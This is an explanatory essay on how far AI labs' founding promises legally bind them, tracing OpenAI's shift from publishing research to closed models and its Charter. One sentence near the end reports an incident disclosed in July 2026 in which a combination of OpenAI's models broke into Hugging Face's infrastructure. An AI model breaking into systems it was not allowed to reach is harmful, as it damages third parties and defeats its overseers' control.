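# Whether AI labs' founding commitments bind them, and why labs moved from open to closed models

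## What can bind an AI lab, and what "open" means

AI laboratories are the companies and nonprofits that train large AI models, and several of them began with a public promise. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 out of concern about safety and wrote a public purpose into its legal form. Meta, xAI and some Chinese and European developers have released models that anyone can download, and their executives have often presented this as a principle. Several of these labs later changed their structure or stopped publishing what they once had, and donors, former employees and rivals have argued over whether they were free to do so.

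How far a promise binds a lab depends mostly on the kind of document it appears in, because that determines who can sue over a breach and who can change the wording. For American labs, the document usually falls under Delaware law, because a corporation's internal affairs follow the law of the state where it is incorporated, and OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. California law also matters, since the state's attorney general supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

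### The forms a promise can take

A lab can make its most formal promises in its certificate of incorporation, the document founders file with a state to create a corporation and set its legal purpose. A donor can put conditions on how the lab spends a gift. A lab can also make promises in a contract with an investor, an employee or a business partner. If it incorporates as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a kind of for-profit company, it names a public benefit in its certificate, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' interests. A state's attorney general can demand promises in exchange for not opposing a deal. Anything else a lab says, from a safety policy on its website to its chief executive's remark in an interview, is not backed by a legal instrument.

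| Form of the promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it, and by what vote |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in a nonprofit's certificate | The attorney general; in California also the nonprofit itself, its directors and its officers | A majority of the whole board, unless the certificate demands more; assets already in hand stay committed to charity |
| Condition attached to a gift | The attorney general; in California also the nonprofit's insiders and anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the gift | The board cannot do it alone; as a rule the donor must consent or a court must approve |
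| Contract | The parties | The parties, by agreement |
| A PBC's stated benefit | Shareholders who together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | The board, followed by a majority of the outstanding voting shares, unless the certificate demands more |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | Both sides, in writing, if the terms follow OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California |
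| Published policy or executive's statement | Nobody, merely because the lab departed from it; regulators or customers may act if it deceived people | Management, without a vote |

Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* allows a corporation to amend its certificate to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. In a company with shares, the board must first pass a resolution, and a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. Shareholders cannot start the process, so the board always has a veto (Open Casebook, *DGCL Sec. 242*). In a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, a majority of the board can normally change the purposes alone. Founders can make this harder by writing a higher voting threshold into the certificate, which only that higher majority can then remove.

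A lab might also ignore its purpose clause without amending it, in which case the timing of a challenge matters. Under Delaware Code's *Powers*, an act is not void just because it was outside the corporation's powers. A shareholder may ask a court to stop the act, the corporation may claim compensation from the directors or officers responsible, and the attorney general may sue to halt the unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation. A Widener Law blog post describes a shareholder's challenge to a merger that allegedly violated the company's charter. The court let a claim against the directors go ahead but would not undo the merger, because the plaintiff had not tried to stop it beforehand. The post treats the rule's reach in this case as unexpected. For graver abuses, the attorney general can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter under the section reproduced in Justia's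 *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, though a remedy this drastic probably matters more as a threat.

### Why a nonprofit can earn money but not pay it out

A nonprofit may run a business, sell products, pay high salaries and end the year with a large surplus. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists Carlsberg, Rolex, IKEA and the *Guardian* among the businesses that nonprofits or charitable trusts own or control. But a nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot distribute its surplus to them. The IRS, the US tax authority, bars tax-exempt charities from letting any part of their net earnings benefit a private shareholder or individual. Economists call this ban on distributing profits the nondistribution constraint. It becomes a problem when a lab needs capital. Nobody can buy a share in a nonprofit's future profits, so a nonprofit lab that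 wants investors has to create a for-profit subsidiary and let them invest in that.

The constraint covers what the nonprofit already owns as well as what it earns. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes a charity's assets as "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes. If the directors close the organisation, its assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. If the board instead votes to rewrite the purpose clause, the money and technology the charity built up under the old clause remain bound to the old purpose. This is a large part of why a nonprofit's purpose is harder to abandon than the voting rule alone suggests.

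Without owners, a nonprofit also has nobody with money at stake to watch its managers. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* proposes that a shared purpose can replace some of that monitoring by aligning what employees and managers want with what the organisation is for. The theory may well explain why nonprofit businesses survive (part of the evidence is anecdotal), but it doesn't help an outsider who thinks the managers have abandoned the purpose.

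### Who speaks for the beneficiaries

American law normally relies on the state attorney general, rather than a charity's beneficiaries, to sue to enforce the charity's purpose. If beneficiaries could sue, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity would have some eight billion potential plaintiffs. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". In California, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, under the statute in Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598*. A charitable trust is property given for a specific charitable purpose, which the recipient is legally required to use for that purpose. The traditional reason for the arrangement, according to a California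 State Senate document, is that usually nobody else is willing to take on the burden of a lawsuit or could properly represent the public.

However, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) noted in *Turner v. Victoria* that California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, and that the attorney general had told the court he could not police them alone. He may not hear of a breach, may lack the inside knowledge to see why it matters, or may review a case and decline to pursue it. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the attorney general had concluded that planned changes at a college would not harm the public interest, but a minority of the trustees sued. The Supreme Court of California allowed the suit, reasoning that trustees are few in number and better placed than anyone to spot a breach.

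California's legislature later wrote a list of permitted plaintiffs into statute. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, a suit for breach of charitable trust may come from:

- the nonprofit itself, or a member acting in its name
- an officer or a director
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition fails)
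- the attorney general, or a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue

Ordinary employees and users are not on the list, and neither are donors as such. The parties in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI disputed how much a donor must show to qualify. Even a plaintiff with standing (the right to sue) may not get a deal reversed, because the court cannot cancel a contract if another party gave something of value in good faith and without actual notice of the charitable restriction.

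Directors are probably the most formidable private enforcers, and *Turner* strengthened their position. Debra Turner sued four fellow directors of a charitable foundation over their handling of a $15 million settlement. At the next board election, they re-elected one another but not her, then argued that she had lost her standing to sue when she lost her seat. The court disagreed, because otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by voting out the plaintiff. A director who sues over a Californian charity's mission can therefore continue the suit after being voted off the board.

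### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

In Delaware, a "public benefit corporation" is a for-profit company. California uses the same term for an ordinary charity, as the California Department of Justice guide explains. From here on, the term has only its Delaware meaning.

Under section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The section doesn't rank or weight these interests. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that held back a profitable model for safety's sake would meet this standard, and a board that released the same model for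 the revenue very likely would too. The law lets directors put the mission first and gives them quite strong protection if they do, but it rarely compels them to.

Under the statute's explicit terms, the stated benefit does not give directors a duty to its intended beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the public benefit may reduce their own returns. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to hold between them at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. For a private lab worth $300 billion, 2% is about $6 billion of stock, so only founders and a few very large investors could sue. After a listing, a moderately rich individual could qualify.

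Even if a suit succeeds, the directors may not have to pay anything personally. Delaware lets companies shield their directors from damages for failings less serious than bad faith or disloyalty, and a failure to balance interests counts as neither unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, with objectives, standards and facts about its progress. The public can read the report only if the certificate or bylaws require publication or the company chooses to publish it.

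The current Delaware Code subchapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs) has no separate procedure for dropping PBC status, so the ordinary rule for amendments applies, which requires a board resolution and then approval by a majority of the outstanding voting shares. The act in which the Delaware General Assembly created PBCs also gave shareholders appraisal rights (the right to have a court value their shares and to receive that price in cash) for certain changes of status, but the subchapter no longer provides for those rights. A lab that wants its PBC status to be harder to drop has to add its own safeguard, such as a class of shares whose holder must approve any change to the mission. The subchapter still prohibits a nonprofit without shares from merging with a PBC, which matters for labs that began as charities.

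### Contracts, state agreements and bare statements

A contract reaches fewer people than a purpose clause but is often easier to enforce. Delaware Code section 122(18) allows a company to promise current or prospective shareholders that it will not do particular things, or will get a named person's approval first. If the company breaks the promise, the shareholder has the usual remedies for breach of contract and need not show that the directors acted unreasonably. But the contract cannot contradict the certificate of incorporation, and the parties can agree to cancel it at any time, normally without the public having a say.

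An agreement with an attorney general is similar, with the state as the other party. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI has only two parties, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI's board cannot end it alone. The attorney general in office decides whether to enforce the terms.

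A published policy binds a company much less. The company can replace it overnight, and a critic who sues over a broken promise usually has to argue that the company misled customers or investors who relied on it. That is difficult when the policy was vague or the company openly announced the change. Policies still have some force, but only through embarrassment, because staff, journalists and customers can compare them with what the company does.

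### Degrees of openness

A promise to be "open" is also weak because labs use the word to mean different things. An AI model consists of an architecture (the design of the network), weights (the numbers, often many billions, set during training) and the code that runs it. The developer produces the weights by running training code on training data. A developer can publish all, some or none of these.

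The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has set a demanding test for open-source AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot share, but it must describe that data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it.

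An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, even if the developer withholds everything else. Users can run it privately on their own machines and train it further. With the weights alone, they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on, and the licence may restrict how they use it. Releasing only the weights does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, but many companies still call such models "open source", so it is worth checking what a lab released before deciding whether it kept its word.

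The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Paying customers can use most closed models through an app or an API (an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers). The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account, and alter or retire the model. A stricter arrangement limits access to selected users, such as government testers or security companies, typically under contract. Publishing research is a separate choice, so a lab can describe its methods in detail without ever releasing a model, or release a model and say little about how it made it.

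These choices differ in whether a lab can reverse them. Once a lab publishes weights, copies spread to machines it does not control. It can take down the download page or change the licence for the next version, but it cannot recall the existing copies, or patch them all if someone later finds a dangerous use for the model. A lab that withholds the weights can still publish them later. This is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear, but not a decisive one, because researchers cannot study the model in the meantime, and a company that earns money from exclusive access has a growing reason never to release the weights.

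Weights that a lab has published stay public even if its managers change their minds, and no court has to enforce this. A promise to publish the next model has no such protection, and the lab can break it by doing nothing.

### The same promise in six forms

Suppose a lab called Tern promised in 2020 to "share our research", but in 2026 it stopped publishing papers and weights and began selling access to its models instead. Its managers say selling access is a way of sharing. A donor, a shareholder, an employee and a user all disagree.

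If the promise is a nonprofit's purpose clause, there are no shareholders to complain. The donor, the employee and the user can each write to the attorney general and, in California, ask for permission to sue as a relator, but none of them has standing merely because Tern disappointed them. A dissenting director would be in a much better position. The wording would also matter, because "share our research" leaves managers room for interpretation that "publish the weights of every model" would not.

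Suppose instead that the donor gave $5 million on the written condition that Tern spend it only on research it publishes. The donor may then have a contractual interest in the money, which would let it sue. The claim would cover only that $5 million, not the rest of Tern's work. If Tern spent the gift on published research in 2021, it has kept the promise.

A contract would let whoever signed it enforce its terms. A shareholder whose investment agreement requires Tern to publish its results within a year can sue if Tern misses the deadline, and so can an employee whose contract has a similar clause. The user has agreed only to Tern's terms of service, which probably contain nothing about publication.

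If Tern is a PBC and sharing research is its stated benefit, a shareholder with 0.5% of a private Tern has to find others with another 1.5% to sue. They must then show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved the change. An employee's stock options don't count toward the 2% until the employee exercises them. Meanwhile, the board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares could delete the clause.

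If Tern had made the promise to an attorney general, the donor, shareholder, employee and user could each send the office evidence and ask it to act, but none of them could force it to. If the promise appeared only on Tern's website, the donor can stop giving, the shareholder can try to sell, the employee can resign and explain why in public, and the user can switch to another lab's models. The user can also keep running any weights Tern published before 2026, subject to the licence.

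## OpenAI's founding promise of openness and its move to closed models

OpenAI's founders wrote about openness in several documents between 2015 and 2017, including a public announcement, the certificate of incorporation, an application for tax exemption and a registration with California's attorney general. The certificate had the most legal force, and its wording on openness was heavily qualified. By the end of 2020 OpenAI was selling access to its best language model without publishing the weights, and in 2023 it stopped disclosing even the size of its best model.

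### The announcement and the certificate

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 in a post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director. They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that any patents would be "shared with the world". The patent promise is firm, but the one about publishing only commits OpenAI to encourage its researchers. The post does not use the phrase "open source" or promise to release trained models. Some of the press reported a broader promise, including Higginbotham (2015), who wrote in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* on the day of the announcement that OpenAI would make any advances public.

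The wording of the post has also changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied it to the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, on the day it came out. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible". This version leaves out the founders' safety condition, so quoting it against OpenAI overstates what they promised.

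OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is dated three days before the announcement. OpenAI later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. The purpose clause commits the nonprofit to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It promises that the public will benefit from the results, and adds that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

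The second of these two promises has several conditions, while the first has none. A promise to "seek" to do something requires effort but not success. The text says "technology" rather than "all technology", so publishing some of it might be enough. "For the public benefit" could be the reason for open-sourcing or a limit on it, and if it is a limit, the board would have no duty to release something it thought would hurt the public. "When applicable" is the loosest part. A judge could have tested a condition such as "when safe" or "unless the law forbids it", but this clause doesn't identify what has to apply or who decides, which in practice leaves the decision to the board.

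OpenAI was much more specific with the tax authority. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it wrote in its 2016 application that it would regularly release its research results and share its software under open source licences. It also wrote that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, though it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property. These were plans, which a charity can change if it reports the change on its annual returns. A nonprofit lawyer whom the Associated Press interviewed for the article thought the application looked typical.

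OpenAI's promise of openness first disappeared from its annual returns, on which a charity must describe its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares these descriptions from 2016 to 2024. The first included the sentence "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI dropped from the return for 2018. Its deletion of the word "safely" from the return for 2024 got more attention and made the headline of *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it has had "one mission" since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. That is a fair account of the goal, but it leaves out openness, which the founding documents presented as one of the means.

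### What the founders told each other

*OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, collects the founders' private emails from court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuits and from OpenAI's own blog posts. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, proposed to Musk that they have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all." So about six months before OpenAI's launch, neither man expected to publish everything.

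In November Altman suggested that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. The bylaws that took effect in January 2016, which OpenAI also filed with California, contain no such rule. If the founders had adopted it, OpenAI would have had a written test for withholding a model and a record of the board applying it.

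The best-known exchange took place on 2 January 2016. A correspondent whose name is redacted had written to Musk that OpenAI's leaders were praising open source in interviews as if it solved the safety problem, and had linked to a critical essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument: if AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would let an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build the unsafe one.

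Sutskever largely accepted this. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the field gets closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

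Recruitment was a serious problem for OpenAI. According to a February 2016 email from Brockman, members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. OpenAI could not match such offers, so it needed other ways to attract researchers, including the freedom to publish.

In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact checker at *Wired*. He wrote that OpenAI thought giving away its research was best in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In all cases, he wrote, OpenAI would give away the benefits. Musk approved the draft.

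These emails are evidence against the charge that OpenAI invented the safety argument once there was money to be made. Sutskever made the argument more than three years before Microsoft invested, and Musk, later the main critic of the closure, agreed to it. The emails do less to justify what OpenAI eventually did, because Sutskever's reason for closing was the danger of research close to AGI, and he did not mention revenue or exclusive licences. People outside the thread, including researchers who took a pay cut for the sake of openness, also had little reason to think it was temporary.

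### What a court could take from the wording

A judge could hardly use the 2015 certificate to order OpenAI to publish a particular model. The board could answer that it had sought to open-source some technology, that this model was not an "applicable" case, or that publication would harm the public. If the judge found "when applicable" ambiguous and consulted the founders' emails, the emails would mostly support the board.

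The clause still required the technology to benefit the public, and the certificate forbade running the corporation for anyone's private gain. A board that never considered publication, or closed a model purely to enrich investors, would have had trouble reconciling that with a duty to "seek" to open-source. But normally only an attorney general or an insider could sue, and they would need evidence of the board's reasons.

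A donor can also argue that the gift itself carried a condition. Musk argued this in a suit that, according to Fortune (2024), also sought to make OpenAI open-source its research. In January 2026 the federal judge in the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that whether he had attached an open-source condition was a genuine factual dispute for trial. In her account of the founding, she quoted the certificate's line on open source without the words "when applicable", but she did not have to interpret the clause at that stage.

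The court had already dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI broke an express contract, without leave to amend, as he acknowledged in his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that no contract set the terms of his donation and that he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter, meaning the certificate. If so, he relied on a document that promised open source only conditionally.

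OpenAI has since replaced the clause. Under the later version, which UCLA legal scholars Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz quote in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), the corporation "will seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit, again "when applicable". Selling access to a closed model is a way of distributing it, so the new wording fits OpenAI's business far better than the old. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), by legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, cites an amended certificate of 23 April 2020. That amendment probably removed the words "open source". If so, the board removed them about five weeks before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the first of its main language models that it kept closed permanently.

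The change would have been easy to make. Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors were also the nonprofit's only members, so the same people voted on an amendment in both roles. In 2017 the directors were Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the president. The certificate required no more than an ordinary majority.

It did, however, dedicate the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to the purposes it listed. Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that before a charity redirects assets to new purposes, a court typically has to find the old ones unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and then approve a replacement as close to them as possible. Someone could argue that technology from before the amendment is still subject to the open-source wording, but that argument would have limited scope. OpenAI published its main language model from that period, GPT-2, in full. GPT-3 came from OpenAI LP, the for-profit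 subsidiary, so a plaintiff would also have to show that the nonprofit's purpose clause governed its subsidiary's releases.

### GPT-2: a delayed release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a post titled *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on about eight million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Ten months earlier, in the OpenAI Charter, it had predicted that safety and security concerns would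 reduce its publishing.

It then released the model in stages:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

During the pauses between releases, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes the groups' work and OpenAI's own. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed the model's output. In one group, 72% judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a later comparison of model sizes, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full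 model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million version, released in August, so publishing the full model in November added little on this measure.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but most of the posts it flagged could still be human writing if GPT-2 text were rare. Suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum come from GPT-2. It would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 posts by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct. OpenAI thought the detector needed to be combined with other methods. It found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the released versions, though it could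 not expect to see every attempt.

Many researchers objected from the start to OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its results. Hugh Zhang argued in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people cope with doctored photographs because they know about Photoshop, and that wide access to GPT-2 would teach them a similar scepticism about text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, gave a more technical reason for releasing generators. It found that Grover, a news generator the team had built, was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative. This suggests that withholding a generator deprives others of a good tool for detecting its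 output.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model achieved very little after August 2019, when two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI had some commercial interest in withholding GPT-2. It announced OpenAI LP less than a month after GPT-2, and a model supposedly too dangerous to publish was excellent publicity for a company about to look for investors. But it had no GPT-2 product to protect, and it released the full weights four months after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, which it would not have done if the safety argument had been an excuse for keeping the model proprietary. The main reason for withholding the model seems to have been safety, or at least a wish to establish careful habits before models became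 more dangerous. Critics were probably right, though, that the fear was overstated for this model.

### GPT-3: access without weights

Before OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it had signed a contract that restricted openness. Gonzalez Rogers recounts that the nonprofit and OpenAI LP both entered a development agreement with Microsoft in July 2019. Among other things, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of their models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. The order does not name the model. This commitment was more precise than the purpose clause, because it had a fixed term and a counterparty that could sue over a breach. The nonprofit agreed to it while still bound by its certificate to seek to open-source technology "when applicable".

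GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In May 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper that covered the model's size, architecture and sources of training data, but it did not release the weights. In June it opened an API instead. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), its tax return for that year, describes a private beta for selected developers, who had to follow OpenAI's usage rules, and a review of every app before it went live.

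In its June 2020 post announcing its API, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model's weights. The first was that revenue would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that large models are expensive and difficult to run, so publishing the weights would mainly help big companies, while an API would let small ones use the model too. The third was that an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, for example by cutting off a customer.

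All three reasons had some merit. Few people in 2020 owned hardware that could run a model of that size. OpenAI reported in *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) that the abuse it saw through the API differed from what it had feared most. It had worried a good deal about disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It could learn this because requests passed through its own servers.

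In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let it use the underlying model in its own products while everyone else still had to use the API. Musk said publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open". None of OpenAI's safety arguments required exclusivity. The API already protected against misuse, and refusing the same terms to a second careful company protected only the value of Microsoft's deal. A defender could reply that the money paid for the computing OpenAI needed to stay at the frontier, and that its mission depended on being there. That is a serious argument, but it concerns funding the mission rather than the dangers of GPT-3.

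In 2022 Meta gave researchers access on request to the weights of OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3, and the international BigScience project let anyone download BLOOM, a model of similar size. OpenAI had faced roughly the same situation in August 2019, when weights comparable to GPT-2's were already public, and had published its own within three months. This time it had paying customers and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, and it did not publish the weights. It did publish the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model, in September 2022, so it had not stopped releasing models altogether. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI having become reluctant to give away the models it sold. Concern about misuse would explain part of it too, since a capable text generator is easier to abuse than a transcription tool, but for GPT-3 the commercial interest probably mattered more.

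### GPT-4: withholding the description

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about two months after Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion. As expected, OpenAI did not publish the weights. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it also declined to disclose the model's size, its architecture, the hardware and amount of computing used to train it, how the training data was assembled, or the training method. It had disclosed most of this for GPT-3. The report briefly cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as the reasons.

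The report did contain exam and benchmark scores, and it explained how OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. An accompanying system card described dangerous behaviour that OpenAI and more than 50 outside experts had found in testing. OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Other researchers could check less. For instance, a model may score well on an exam only because it saw the questions during training and remembers them. Without the training data, researchers had to rely on OpenAI's own tests for this.

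The safety reason for withholding the weights is harder to apply to details such as GPT-4's parameter count, which a criminal couldn't use. The danger would have to come from other developers, who could use such details to catch up faster, leading labs to race and spend less time on safety. OpenAI did raise this concern in the system card. But a company with no interest in safety would also keep these details from competitors, so we can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered.

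Sutskever gave a more useful account the day after the release, when he told James Vincent of *The Verge* that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more potent. There is little reason to doubt this ranking, since he was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and the admission did not flatter the lab. When asked about the training data, he replied that data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Vincent also mentioned that a list of the training data could help copyright holders sue, a possible motive that OpenAI had not given.

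In the same interview, Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." This seems inconsistent with his January 2016 email, which described openness as a phase that would end as AI got closer. Perhaps he meant that the phase had lasted too long. But the email gave danger as the reason for ending it, whereas in 2023 he said the main reason was competition.

### Release practice in late 2026

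As of December 2026, OpenAI still keeps the weights of its most capable models private and offers the models through its own products and API. It made one notable exception for language models in August 2025, when it published the weights of the less capable gpt-oss models.

OpenAI's rules on how it decides to release a model have become more formal since its 2025 restructuring. It agreed with the California Attorney General that the board of its public benefit corporation would consider only the mission, and not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this separates safety from competition, which the GPT-4 report cited together as reasons for withholding technical details. A director can cite safety for holding back a model, but is not supposed to consider revenue in that decision. The rule doesn't give anyone a right to have a model published, and OpenAI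 can still withhold one for purely competitive reasons when safety is not at issue.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews models before release. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has said that it delayed a model by asking for more data before a final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not for Private Gain welcomes this but notes that outsiders know little about when or why the committee has stepped in. It also questions how independently the nonprofit was supervising the company, partly because of an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a combination of its models had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. If the November 2015 proposal had gone into the bylaws, OpenAI would have had a rule from the beginning requiring board consent for dangerous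 releases, but that rule would not have covered damage a model does before release.

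## The OpenAI Charter and the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman

Openness was one of several ways OpenAI promised to serve humanity. In April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that included a promise to help a rival under certain conditions. From 2019 its investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission above profit, and its contract with Microsoft excluded AGI. The nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

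### The promise to stop competing

In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says its "primary fiduciary duty", the obligation to put another's interests first, is to humanity. It promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also commits to safety research and says it must stay at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

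OpenAI's most unusual promise is to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is "value-aligned", takes safety seriously and is likely to reach AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

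OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a project met these conditions, even though its managers compete with that project for customers and staff. The Charter names no outside body to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or to estimate its chance of success. The two-year figure is only an example of what a trigger "might" be, and the Charter doesn't specify whether assisting means lending researchers, providing computing power or sharing model weights.

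The words "before we do" could also let OpenAI avoid helping a rival that has passed the Charter's example threshold. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years but puts its own chance at 70%. OpenAI could then say that it expects to get there first and owes no help. If the rival had made the same promise and were equally confident in itself, neither would stop competing. The promise would work best if one careful lab were visibly far ahead. By May 2025, OpenAI was describing "a world of many great AGI companies", where the trigger is hardest to apply.

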